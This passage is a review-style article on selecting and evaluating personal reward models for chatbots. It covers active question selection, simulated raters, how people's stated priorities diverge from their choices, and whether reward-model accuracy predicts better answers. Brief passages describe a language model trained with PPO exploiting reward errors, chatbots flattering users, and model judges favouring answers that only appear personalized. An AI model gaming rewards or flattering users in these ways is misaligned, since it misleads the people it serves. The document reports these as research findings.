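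On a public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, the simple rule consistently gave more accurate reward models than choosing questions at random or using any of four other methods. It also did better in best-of-N selection with eight answers, although some of those differences were within the margin of error.

These results don't carry over easily to one rater. The labels came from many people, and the program collected them in batches of 50, so the first batch would exhaust most users' patience. The theory is also about getting every pair right, including near-ties, which can take many labels. A synthetic test with only 100 pairs used up to 20,000. A rater who barely prefers one answer to another loses little if the model gets that pair wrong, and is also more likely to mislabel it.

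*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in a different setting, training language models with direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The active method picked the prompts where the language model was least certain, then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. Reward models and versions of GPT-5 supplied the preferences. Active selection did not significantly improve win rate over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

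Active selection did help in one case. When Gemma-2B, a small model, was trained on harmlessness, random selection sometimes ruined its general abilities, while active selection kept them intact. The difference was far smaller with the other models.

The study is a good reason to include random questions as a baseline, but it isn't strong evidence against active selection for a rater. A language model in training keeps producing new answers, and nearly any comparison of them can help train it. But a comparison doesn't help choose between two fixed reward models if both order the answers the same way. Active selection also takes much less extra time with fixed models, because they need to score each answer only once. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, on models with at most 7 billion parameters.

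A program's starting assumptions can matter as much as how it chooses questions. In simulations by Merker and colleagues, the standard program and the improved one both chose the most informative question each time. The improved one started by treating whatever the demonstrations had neglected as uncertain, instead of relying on the demonstrations. Its results were 13.0% better after five questions and 11.3% better after ten.

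### Why simulated raters make methods look better

Simulated raters are cheap, can label many comparisons without tiring, and have true preferences that researchers know. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* cites a review which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the preference-based learning algorithms proposed from 2012 to 2024 on people other than themselves.

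The distortion is greatest when researchers build the rater from the same reward models that the method selects or combines, because one candidate or a weighted sum of candidates can then match the rater's underlying preferences exactly. Suppose a simulated rater follows one candidate's preferences but answers against them 20% of the time, and each rival agrees with that candidate on half of all pairs. That candidate then matches the rater on 80% of the pairs where it and a rival disagree, and Hoeffding's bound requires 17 answers on such pairs, or 34 on random pairs. With the same selection method but a different rater, the bound required 96, or 480, for the 70% and 65% models.

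In one experiment, Barreto and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by keeping the reward model that simulated the new rater out of training. But a reward model's judgments are probably more consistent than a person's, and more similar to those of other reward models.

Simulated populations also tend to have tastes that are unusually easy to tell apart. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* planted two groups with exactly opposite preferences in PRISM's answers to check that its method could find them. This check shows that the method isn't broken, but not how many answers it would need for people who differ slightly in many ways.

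Adding random errors makes a simulated rater more realistic, but the results can be hard to interpret. Qu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the simulated rater and reversed some of its choices. With 30% reversed, the final score fell only from 0.656 to 0.649. With half reversed, the choices contained almost no information about the user, yet the score was still 0.610, compared with 0.451 for an untrained reward network. About three quarters of the improvement remained, so the score apparently measures something besides learned taste.

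Kirk and colleagues found that language models playing particular people predicted those people poorly. A method that works for such a simulated rater may therefore also have learned the language model's own tendencies.

Simulations aren't always misleading. In the user study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, agents trained on people's ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones. But the participants were rating how well an agent did a task with a known goal, and simulated ratings could be much less accurate for personal taste.

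### Letting the rater be undecided

Most of these counts assume the rater must pick one of two answers. Flanigan and Si simulated people who allocate something scarce to one of five candidates and weigh five characteristics. Such a person may be undecided because nothing important separates two candidates, or because strong reasons conflict.

An undecided answer can be more informative than a choice. Choosing A shows only that the rater's reasons for A outweigh the reasons for B, perhaps by a lot. When a rater is undecided between strong reasons, the two sides nearly balance, which sets both an upper and a lower limit on their relative weight.

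With moderate indecision, the total error in the weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and reached 0.014 after 100. With forced choices, the error was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though the program had an exact model of how people made those choices. Discarding the undecided answers left an error of 0.34. Having people say why they were undecided made almost no difference, so a single "can't decide" button would be enough.

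The improvement in actual decisions was smaller in absolute terms. After 25 questions, the program that used indecision lost 0.03% of the available value on average, compared with 1.2% for forced choices. Forced choices did better only when people were undecided about nearly everything. Flanigan and Si also point out that real people might press the button to avoid thinking, and that the benefit may shrink if the program doesn't choose its questions actively.

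Some of a rater's priorities can't be learned from comparisons, however many are collected. Flanigan and Si prove this for certain priorities about a whole pattern of decisions, such as not harming one group disproportionately. A chatbot user might want a fair mix of political sources over a month. Each answer could be fine by itself, so the program would have to ask the user about the mix directly.

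Asking the rater to rank several answers also gets more from each question, though less than one bit per pair, because the order of some pairs follows from others. Ranking five answers orders ten pairs but supplies at most 6.9 bits, and ranking twelve orders 66 pairs but supplies at most 28.8 bits.

A program can also tell the rater what to look at. In Merker and colleagues' user study, briefly explaining what the robot was unsure about improved the learned rewards and made the questions easier to answer. The simulations suggest that a program should not do this for too long. When only one consideration was missing, results peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers no longer showed how to balance that consideration against the others.

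### A practical stopping rule

A rater with eight candidates and the patience for about 60 questions could use them as follows:

1. Include a good pooled model among the candidates. Draw 20 random pairs from the kinds of prompts the rater normally sends, mix them in with the other questions, and ignore the answers when choosing a model.
2. Use about 15 questions to reduce the list to two. Assume an error rate of at least 30%, so that one slip doesn't eliminate a good candidate.
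3. If the two finalists agree on at least 95% of the rater's usual pairs, stop, because their accuracies can differ by at most 5 points.
4. Otherwise, ask about random pairs that the finalists order differently until one leads by six. If the questions run out first, keep the pooled model if it is a finalist, or else the model that is ahead.
5. Measure the winner's accuracy on the 20 answers set aside in the first step.

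The 20 test answers are enough to detect when the selected model is no better than guessing, since a model that guesses would get 14 or more right only about 6% of the time. But a measured accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. With 100 test answers, the margin would still be about 9 points.

A test of 20 comparisons is also too small to show that the winner beats the pooled model by 5 points. If the two models disagree on 20% of pairs, only about four of the 20 answers help to compare them. The rater could keep answering one random comparison a day, but collecting 480 would take 16 months, and by then their tastes may have changed.

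## Where stated preferences differ from actual judgments

A rater may say that accuracy matters most to them and then keep choosing the longer of two answers. Psychologists were studying mismatches like this decades before chatbots existed, using a method called policy capturing. Each participant judges many cases that differ on a few listed facts, known as cues. A regression then finds the weights that best reproduce the person's ratings:

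rating ≈ b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_kx_k

Here x₁ to x_k are the cues, and the fitted weights b₁ to b_k are the person's policy. The researchers also ask the person how much each cue mattered, often by having them divide 100 points among the cues. The person sees the same cues that go into the regression, so the stated and fitted weights at least refer to the same things.

### Reported and fitted weights

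In an influential review, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) concluded that people overestimate the importance of minor cues and underestimate the few that matter most. Summers and colleagues (1970) had students judge nations on four cues. Although 98% of the students said they had used all four, weights fitted to their judgments showed that only 26% had. *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995) reviews this research before applying judgement analysis to British family doctors.

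Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, had students rate 100 possible roommates. They fitted weights to 70 of each student's ratings and tested them on the other 30. The fitted weights predicted those 30 ratings better than the weights the student reported, so their advantage didn't come just from overfitting. In the best of the experiment's four versions, the average correlation between reported and fitted weights was about 0.73. In an earlier study by the same researchers, it was only 0.2.

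The weights people report predict their judgments better when there are fewer cues. Cook and Stewart (1975) tried seven ways of asking university staff and students how they judged applications, and found little difference between them. With three cues, reported weights explained 72 to 76% of the variation in judgments, compared with 79 to 83% for weights fitted to the judgments themselves. With seven cues, reported weights explained 49 to 58% and fitted weights 67 to 76%. Kirwan and colleagues (1986) found that equal weights were more accurate than reported weights for 49 of 89 doctors, although most other studies found reported weights more accurate.

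Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people can't directly observe what causes their judgments, so they rely on theories about what ought to matter. Their reports are then correct only when the real influence is an obvious one. This would explain why a rater mentions accuracy and not length.

Some of the errors in people's reports may come from the 100-point format rather than from ignorance of their own policies. People are bad at expressing relationships as numbers, and tend to call even a correlation of 0.6 or 0.8 small. Harries also describes an experiment by Ekegren (1983) in which participants explained their policies well enough for listeners to reproduce their judgments.

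Harries's own results suggest another source of error. In one experiment, doctors saw only the facts about a patient that they asked for. The weights they reported matched what they looked up more closely than what affected their decisions. On average, only four of the 12 or 13 available cues had a detectable influence. Similarly, a chatbot user might check both answers for accuracy, find no errors, and choose the friendlier one. If this user reported caring about accuracy, that would be true but wouldn't help predict the choice.

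### Whether people recognize their own policy

If people could recognize their own policy, a rater could pick a reward model from a list of described candidates without making any comparisons. Harries tested whether the doctors could recognize theirs about ten months after they made their original decisions. Each doctor looked at 12 bar charts of fitted weights, including their own, and picked the three most likely to be theirs. They then did the same with charts of reported weights.

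| Decision | Own fitted policy among three picks | Own reported policy among three picks | Own fitted policy picked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol-lowering drugs | 17 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Migraine prevention | 12 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Hormone replacement therapy | 1 of 8 | 4 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| Expected from guessing | 25% | 25% | 8% |

The doctors clearly beat chance on cholesterol drugs. The migraine result is borderline, since guessing would produce 12 or more correct picks about 5% of the time. (Harries gives 2.9%, which is the chance of exactly 12.) The third task had too few doctors to show much. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, the published version of this research, emphasizes that the doctors recognized their own reported policies no better than the fitted ones. Reilly and Doherty's students also recognized their policies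 far more often than chance, but in three of four versions they recognized the reported policies better than the fitted ones.

This is real self-knowledge, but not enough for choosing a reward model. A doctor who trusted their first pick would have ended up with someone else's policy at least three times in four. The loss might be small if that policy was similar to their own. But doctors whose reported policies resembled other doctors' were more likely to find their own, so Harries suspected that doctors may have picked the policy closest to a professional ideal. If raters choose models the same way, someone with unusual tastes could pick a respectable one that predicts their judgments badly. Showing raters the answers that each model prefers would be safer, though it means asking them for comparisons.

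### Seven priorities in PRISM

PRISM allows a similar test with chatbots because its participants stated their priorities before rating any answers. The participants were crowdworkers, including samples that matched the US and UK populations. They described themselves and what they wanted from an AI, and rated the importance of several attributes from 0 to 100. They then held up to seven conversations, some on any subject and others about their values or a controversial topic. Up to four language models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. After each conversation, participants rated their favorite opening answer on the same attributes, said how much each attribute had affected their choice, and wrote comments.

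The importance ratings don't distinguish people very well. Helpfulness averaged 90, factuality 89, fluency 87, safety 81, multiple viewpoints 76 and creativity 70. Only the average for reflecting the participant's own values was much lower, at 54. Some people gave all seven attributes the same rating.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* compares these priorities with 29,347 ratings of opening answers by 1,396 participants. The researchers measured 12 features of each answer's text. Seven were meant to represent the surveyed attributes, and the survey didn't ask about the other five. The analysis compares only ratings that the same person gave to answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't matter that some people give higher ratings than others. It also adjusts for which model wrote the answer. The table shows how much the rating changed when a feature increased by one standard deviation,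 which is a typical difference between answers to one prompt.

| Feature | Surveyed attribute it represents | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and reminders that the writer is an AI | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| No cut-off or repeated text | Fluency | +1.58 |
| Words of caution | Safety | +0.05 |

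Length had the largest weight, although nobody had been asked about it. This doesn't show that people want very long answers. Under PRISM's length limit, the median answer was 57 words, so someone who prefers 90 words to 50 may still dislike 900.

People who gave an attribute a higher priority did not clearly reward the matching text feature more, such as words of caution for safety. Across all seven attributes, with priorities measured relative to each person's own average, a priority one standard deviation higher was associated with an average increase of only 0.09 rating points in the weight on the matching feature (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25).

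Most of these text features were poor measures of the attributes. Words of caution were almost unrelated to how safe people thought an answer was. The count of numbers and capitalized words was hardly better as a measure of factuality. People did find longer answers more factual and answers with lists more helpful.

The researchers therefore tried a different measure, based on how other participants had perceived each language model. For example, they tested whether people who valued creativity gave higher ratings to models that others had found especially creative. The average effect of a stated priority was 0.93 points. It disappeared when the researchers matched priorities with the wrong attributes, such as creativity with safety, so people weren't just rewarding models that seemed good at everything. A combination of all 12 text features, weighted by how well they predicted people's perceptions,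 gave an effect of 0.42 points.

The stated priorities are therefore somewhat related to people's ratings. But 0.93 points is tiny compared with the median gap of 52 points between a person's highest and lowest ratings in a conversation, and it hardly helps predict which answer they will prefer.

### Requests and reasons

Participants' comments were more informative about the weight they gave length than their relative priorities among the seven attributes, which added no detectable information. Text-matching rules found that 7% of participants had asked for shorter answers at least once and 24% had asked for longer ones. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight. This was also true when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations, so the comments weren't merely describing ratings the person had already given.

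The estimates imply that someone who asked for shorter answers in half of their other conversations would still rate longer answers higher, but by about 2.5 points per standard deviation of length instead of 5.6. The true difference could be larger, because the rules for detecting these requests found only about a fifth of them, and about a quarter of what they flagged was wrong. Oddly, requests for shorter answers in the same conversation were unrelated to how much weight the person gave length there.

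The reasons people gave for a choice were much less useful for finding such features. People who said they chose an answer for its creativity usually also rated it as creative, but stated reasons had almost no relation to measurable differences between the answers. People may describe their impressions accurately without identifying what in the text produced them.

### Stable differences that are hard to measure

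The stable differences between PRISM participants were largest for length. With everyone's ratings on a common scale, the average weight on length was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer the shorter answer when everything else is equal, and a pooled model would be wrong about length for them.

To test how well short histories identify such people, the researchers split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights separately for each half. The correlation between the two sets of estimates, averaged over the 12 features, was only 0.02. Correlations were also below 0.05 when they simulated people with lasting differences of the estimated size, so a low correlation would be expected with so little data and doesn't show that the differences are imaginary.

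The researchers then tested whether knowing more about a person helped predict their preferred answers in conversations left out of the training data. A simple pooled model ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly.

| Information added to the pooled model | Change in pairwise accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Stated priorities, applied to text features | −0.23 |
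| Stated priorities, applied to others' perceptions of the models | +0.02 |
| The person's own feature weights | −0.02 |
| The person's written wishes for an AI | +0.06 |
| Requests about length and comments on formatting | +0.13 |
| Which language models the person had liked | +0.13 |
| A better pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

A gain of 0.13 percentage points is about one more correct prediction in 770. Only the gain from requests and comments was statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers tested 12 kinds of personal information, so they had about a one-in-four chance of seeing at least one such gain even if none of them helped.

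The person's own weights improved predictions of the ratings, but not of which answer would be rated higher. That improvement matters if a program has to decide whether any answer is good enough for a particular user, but not if it only has to pick the best one available.

### Readers of fiction

Personal taste should be easier to find in creative writing, because two readers can disagree without either being wrong. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) uses a method similar to policy capturing, fitting a separate model to each reader's judgments of stories. The fitted weights fell into two groups, one with weights mostly from general readers and the other with weights mostly from critics and experts.

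In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) collected stated preferences and actual choices from 60 readers. The readers first answered a survey about how much they read, why, which genres they liked and how much they valued 12 qualities, such as an original style or a surprising plot. Each reader then chose the text they preferred from each of 100 pairs. The texts were mostly 150-word extracts from old and modern fiction, poetry and online stories, and some were written by language models. The survey came first because reading the extracts might have changed the readers' ideas about their own taste.

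Readers' tastes varied. Three readers judged each pair, and their average agreement was 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This means two readers made the same choice about 57% of the time. The table shows how well different methods predicted individual readers' choices.

| Information about the reader | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90 choices | Fine-tuned language model | 75.8% |
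| 90 choices | Logistic regression | 62.4% |
| Profile written from 90 choices | Prompted language model | 61.4% |
| Survey answers and demographics | Prompted language model | 61.4% |
| Survey answers, demographics and profile | Prompted language model | 61.3% |
| Five random choices | Prompted language model | 56.5% |

Chung and colleagues conclude that stated preferences were of limited use and recommend collecting choices where possible. But their model's score of 75.8% is probably too high. They trained it for ten rounds, tested it on the same ten pairs after each round, and reported the best score. If ten programs guessed at random on ten pairs, the best would average about 74%. The overestimate here must be smaller, because one model's scores in successive rounds are much more alike than the scores of ten separate guessers, but the published results don't show how small. Logistic regression,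 whose score was not selected this way, did only one point better than the survey answers.

The survey and the 90 choices may both have added very little, so this result may not mean that a survey is as useful as 90 choices. In another experiment, the same prompted model predicted the majority's choice among three readers, with no information about any of them, and was right about 68% of the time. Given how often the readers agreed, a model this accurate should also match an individual reader about 60% of the time. The survey and the written profile both reached 61.4%, so most of their accuracy could come from the language model's ability to predict what people generally like.

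### Why statements and judgments diverge

Poor self-knowledge is the most obvious explanation, and the best evidence for it comes from policy-capturing studies. Even when people saw exactly the cues used in the regression, they described how they weighed those cues with only moderate accuracy. The chatbot studies are a weaker test because participants never saw the researchers' list of features. Participants' comments about length suggest that people have some insight into qualities they can see and name.

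Poor measurement explains much of the weak result for the seven priorities in PRISM. Measuring the attributes differently raised the average effect from near zero to 0.93. Some of that increase may come from lower noise, because the second measure averages many people's perceptions. The increase therefore doesn't prove that people think in terms of broad impressions instead of concrete features.

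People also want different things in different situations. In the PRISM ratings, the weight a person gave to length varied as much between their own conversations as it did between people. Longer answers had a bigger advantage in conversations on controversial topics than in those where the participant could choose any topic. A single importance rating can't represent this variation. The changes that Keswani and colleagues found between sessions would also make a stated preference less accurate over time.

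Noise makes it hard to check a particular person's statements. If weights from two halves of someone's conversations correlate at 0.02, then even a perfectly accurate self-report would correlate at only about 0.2 with the weights estimated from all the conversations. A developer comparing the two for one user could easily mistake too little data for poor self-knowledge. But random errors in ratings can't account for the average effect of 0.09, because they make such an average less precise without pulling it toward zero.

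For a typical chatbot user, noise is probably the largest obstacle, followed by poor measurement. Both would be easier to fix than poor self-knowledge, because collecting more comparisons can reduce noise, and asking about things a program can measure can improve measurement.

### Which should prevail in a conflict

The case for following raters' judgments is that they concern actual answers. When people state their preferences, they may describe the ones they think they should have. The doctors' reported policies were more alike than their fitted ones, as one would expect if many were repeating what they had learned. A user who asks for challenging, critical answers but always prefers gentle ones may not want criticism. A developer would also be presumptuous to decide that a person's choices don't express what they want.

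A rater's choice can result from a mistake. Research cited in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are and prefer answers that agree with their own views. Someone who wants the truth but picks a confident falsehood has mistaken confidence for accuracy, so the choice doesn't show that they prefer falsehoods. A model that learns to reward confidence will repeat the mistake on future prompts.

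Flattery is a harder case because the user may know that an answer is flattering and enjoy it anyway. Many people would still rather not have a chatbot that exploits that enjoyment, just as someone trying to quit smoking may not want cigarettes in the house. There is a good case for following their considered preference, but it should come from them rather than from the developer's guess about what they would say after thinking it over.

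When a rater's stated preferences conflict with their judgments, it is sensible to follow the judgments on matters of taste, and the stated preferences on matters of fact and limits the rater has set. If a rater says they hate lists but keeps choosing answers with lists, the choices should normally take priority. If they say they want correct medical information but prefer a comforting wrong answer, the stated preference should take priority.

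Adjusting a model to match a rater's stated preference can lower its measured accuracy. Suppose a rater says length shouldn't count, but their choices imply that the longer answer gets 0.85 extra reward, enough for them to pick it 70% of the time when the two answers are otherwise equal. If the shorter answer is better by 0.5 in other respects, the original model gives the longer one a 59% chance of being chosen. With the length term removed, the model favors the shorter answer, as the rater asked, but predicts their choices less accurately. An evaluator who looks only at pairwise accuracy would reject the correction.

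The developer could first show the rater the pattern and ask whether they want to keep it. This is better than guessing, but the rater's answer may be wrong. Johansson and colleagues (2005) found that people will explain choices they never made, so a rater may also invent a justification for a habit. It would help to show them a few of their own choices that seem to have been decided by length and ask whether they would choose the same answer again.

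### Questions worth asking

The most useful questions are about things a rater can see and a program can measure. "Was this answer too long?" is better than "How important is conciseness to you?", and it should be asked after the rater has read some answers. Questions about formatting and tone are also worth trying, although the evidence for them is weaker. In PRISM, people's comments on formatting had no clear relation to how they rated lists and headings.

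It also makes sense to ask raters when a preference applies. A rater who wants brief answers about cooking may want long ones about a contract, and it could take dozens of comparisons to discover this. Asking also helps with needs that comparisons rarely reveal, such as the health condition in Fell's study or a subject the rater doesn't want mentioned.

Asking people how much they value factuality or helpfulness is hardly worthwhile, because nearly everyone rates both highly. If a developer needs attribute weights, asking about three attributes is better than asking about seven. Demographic questions made predictions worse in the PRISM analysis.

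Raters should be asked for their reasons only after they finish the comparisons, because explaining earlier could change the judgments that the reward model is supposed to predict. Harries cites experiments by Wilson and Schooler (1991) in which people who analyzed their reasons agreed less with experts than people who simply made a judgment.

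## Whether the best-matching model also yields better answers

A chatbot user sees the answers that result from a reward model's scores, but not the scores themselves. A model that predicts 75% of someone's past choices is therefore useful to that person only if it leads to better answers to their next prompts. Two recent papers on personal reward models seem to disagree about whether a model's accuracy is a good guide to the quality of those answers.

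### Easy pairs and close calls

Reward models make most of their mistakes on answers of similar quality. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 compare pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-5 agreed with the reference ratings on 94% of pairs with a large difference in quality, but only 66% of pairs with a small one. A rater's past comparisons usually include both kinds of pairs. In best-of-N selection, one language model writes all the answers, so most of the choices are between answers of similar quality.

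A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that, among answers to one prompt, the model's scores and the rater's true rewards follow bell curves with correlation ρ. Then

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

and the model captures, on average, a share ρ of the gain that perfect selection would give over a random pick. A model with 70% accuracy captures 59% of the gain, and one with 60% accuracy captures 31%.

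Suppose that half of a rater's past comparisons were easy and the model got 95% of them right, while the other half were close and it got 60% right. If the answers in actual use are all close, the model will capture only 31% of the gain, not the 76% that its overall accuracy of 77.5% would suggest.

Landesberg had GPT-5 grade four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The grades had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings, but choosing answers by these grades captured only 21% of the possible gain. It picked the best answer 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, since some had mostly good answers and others mostly bad ones. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27.

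GPT-5 also gave many answers the same grade. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking it to compare the answers directly raised the captured share from 21% to 61%. Some deliberately easy pairs inflated both figures, but the improvement is another reason to ask a language model for comparisons instead of grades.

### Steering an answer word by word

Best-of-N selection has to generate N answers and show one. Reward-guided decoding writes only one answer and uses the reward model along the way. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the program takes the likeliest next tokens and gives each a score:

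score = log(probability of the token) + β × reward of the answer so far, including that token

The setting β controls how much the reward model influences the text. The program adds the highest-scoring token, then repeats the process.

Most reward models learn only from complete answers, which is a problem when they guide generation token by token. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that Bradley-Terry training on complete answers allows any score for incomplete ones. A reward model with 100% pairwise accuracy on complete answers could score every incomplete one at zero, so it would have no influence on the text until the last token.

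They remedy this by also training the reward model on partial answers, treating the beginning of a preferred answer as preferred. *GenARM* (2024) uses a reward model designed to score individual tokens. A program could also finish the answer for every possible next token and score the completed answers, but this is very slow.

### The selection crisis paper

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether accurate personal reward models also steer a language model's output well. They studied reward-guided decoding because they considered fine-tuning a language model for each user too expensive and best-of-N selection too slow.

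One proposed measure is policy accuracy, where "policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model that acts, here the language model. It is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher under the decoding formula, which combines the language model's probabilities with the reward. Ordinary pairwise accuracy uses the reward alone.

The first of their three datasets has 100 comparisons of Reddit summaries from each of 31 new raters. The second has about 14 comparisons from each of 139 new PRISM participants. They built the third, Pref-LaMP, from the abstracts and titles of research papers. The author's own title counts as the preferred answer, and the rejected answer is the title of a similar paper by someone else.

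These are the results on Reddit summaries for some of the methods, with the largest of three language models:

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Separate small network for each rater | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Pooled model | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| None (language model's probabilities only) | | 64.6% |

Kendall's tau between the two kinds of accuracy was 0.31 with the smallest language model and 0.08 to 0.09 with the two larger ones. On PRISM, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.29. Rezk and colleagues conclude that pairwise accuracy "fails catastrophically" as a way to select a reward model.

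That claim is too strong for these two datasets. On Reddit summaries, LoRe was the most accurate of the methods that work with reward-guided decoding and also had by far the highest policy accuracy, so choosing by accuracy would have worked. On PRISM, the pooled model was the most accurate. Its policy accuracy was slightly below the best with the two smaller language models and slightly above all others with the two larger ones. With only about eight methods to compare, a tau of 0.3 is also compatible with a much stronger relationship.

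Pref-LaMP provides better evidence of a problem because the researchers could check what the language model wrote. They compared the generated titles with the authors' own using ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share. The table shows results for a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Pairwise accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 85.0% | 69.1% | 46.0 |
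| Pooled model that averages over tokens | 84.7% | 78.4% | 38.9 |
| GenARM | 83.9% | 72.1% | 45.2 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 71.0% | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 70.0% | 45.8 |
| No reward model | | | 45.5 |
| Random examples in the prompt | | | 47.4 |
| Similar examples in the prompt | | | 48.9 |

PReF predicted preferences barely better than chance, yet it led to titles about as good as those from the pooled model. The reward model with the highest policy accuracy led to some of the worst titles. The reward models' own scores would not have shown this. GenARM scored the titles it guided above the unguided ones at least 99.8% of the time, although the guided titles were slightly worse by ROUGE-1.

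The simplest method, putting examples of the author's earlier work in the prompt, did best. The examples were chosen for their similarity to the new abstract, and they beat the best reward model by 2.9 points, though the paper's abstract gives 3 to 5. The best reward models did better than the examples with language models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The examples did better at 3 billion, and by a larger margin at 7 billion, so they would probably work at least as well with today's much larger models.

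The experiment is more a test of the steering than of the reward models. The pooled model and LoRe differed by 19 points in accuracy, but their ROUGE-1 scores were within 0.03 points of each other with all four sizes of language model. This suggests that the rewards hardly changed the text, in which case even a perfect reward model might not have helped much.

Pref-LaMP is also a poor test of personal taste. The rejected title belongs to a different paper, so a model can usually pick the right title by checking which one fits the abstract. That would explain why the pooled model did so well. Nobody asked the researchers which title they preferred, and they might well have liked a generated title that shared few words with their own.

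### Personalized RewardBench

Ma, Gao and colleagues built their benchmark from 2,830 questions people asked on online forums. Each question comes with about five criteria drawn from the asker's account of what they needed. For someone having trouble at work, one criterion was communication with their supervisor. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one following the criteria and one deliberately avoiding them.

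Human annotators gave the first kind of answer an average of 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the criteria, and the second kind 1.4 to 1.5. Gemini identified the right answer at least 97.8% of the time when it saw the criteria. Without them, its accuracy was 72% to 76%, the best of the general-purpose judges. Five methods designed for personalization scored lower, at 49% to 68%, although the researchers had to adapt them to a test with only one question per user.

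General-purpose judges became less accurate when given the user's past questions. When another model first turned those questions into likely criteria, the judges regained their accuracy and often did better than with no information about the user.

To test whether more accurate reward models yield better answers, the researchers used six reward models in two ways. In the first, a small language model wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model picked one. In the second, the researchers trained the language model on the reward model's scores using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Another language model then scored the answers from 0 to 1 by the user's criteria.

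| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| None | | 0.136 | 0.136 |

The most accurate of the six reward models gave the best results with both best-of-16 and PPO, but the least accurate, InternLM2 1.8B, came second both times. The rank correlation between accuracy and results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, higher than the 0.03 to 0.14 for two older personalized benchmarks. But with only six models, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.9 to be statistically significant. Without InternLM2 1.8B, the correlations would be 0.7 for best-of-16 and 0.9 for PPO.

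That model may have succeeded because it was choosing among answers written by a language model with only half a billion parameters, whereas Gemini wrote the benchmark's answers. A reward model that is bad at comparing two polished answers could still be good at spotting the least flawed of 16 weak ones.

The choice of reward model mattered more with PPO. With two of the six reward models, the language model gave worse answers after PPO training than before it. The researchers had turned off the usual penalty for moving far from the original model, so the language model could learn to exploit any error in the rewards.

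### Why the two papers differ

The two papers draw different conclusions from similar correlations. Ma, Gao and colleagues call their benchmark a "faithful predictor" of results, but they used a different kind of rank correlation from Rezk and colleagues. By Kendall's tau, Ma, Gao and colleagues' results would be 0.20 for best-of-16 and 0.33 for PPO, similar to the 0.08 to 0.31 that Rezk and colleagues considered a catastrophe.

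The papers differ on whether using a reward model helped. In the benchmark's best-of-16 test, all six reward models improved on the unaided language model, while those in Pref-LaMP made little difference or made the titles worse. A likely reason is how the reward models were used. The best-of-16 test used them to pick from finished answers, which takes the kind of judgment they learn in training, whereas Pref-LaMP used them to steer the language model as it wrote, which requires judging unfinished text.

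The papers also used different measures of success. Word overlap with the author's own title is a narrow measure, and a good title could score poorly on it. In Personalized RewardBench, the judge saw the same criteria that defined the correct answers in the accuracy test, which makes it easier for the judge's verdicts to agree with the accuracy results.

The researchers defend their judge by noting that it agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs. But one answer in each pair was designed to ignore the criteria, so the comparisons were easy. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026), where both answers were attempts to suit the user, a model judge agreed with the majority of three people on about 76% of single answers and 73% of tutoring sessions. Choosing among 16 answers from one language model is more like the comparisons in that paper.

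Model judges can also rate answers highly for only appearing personalized. Zhang, Liu and August found that several gave higher ratings to answers that mentioned a fact about the user, with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning". These mentions made little difference to human judges. A reward model that favors such phrases could score well with a model judge but annoy the person it is meant to serve.

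### Choosing from a larger pool

If a language model writes 64 answers instead of four, the best one should suit the rater better, but only a good selector will find it. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) measured how much selectors miss. A 7-billion-parameter language model wrote headlines, paper titles, tweets, answers to questions and explanations of recommendations, with information about the user in its prompt. The researchers scored each text by its word overlap with a reference, usually one that the user had written.

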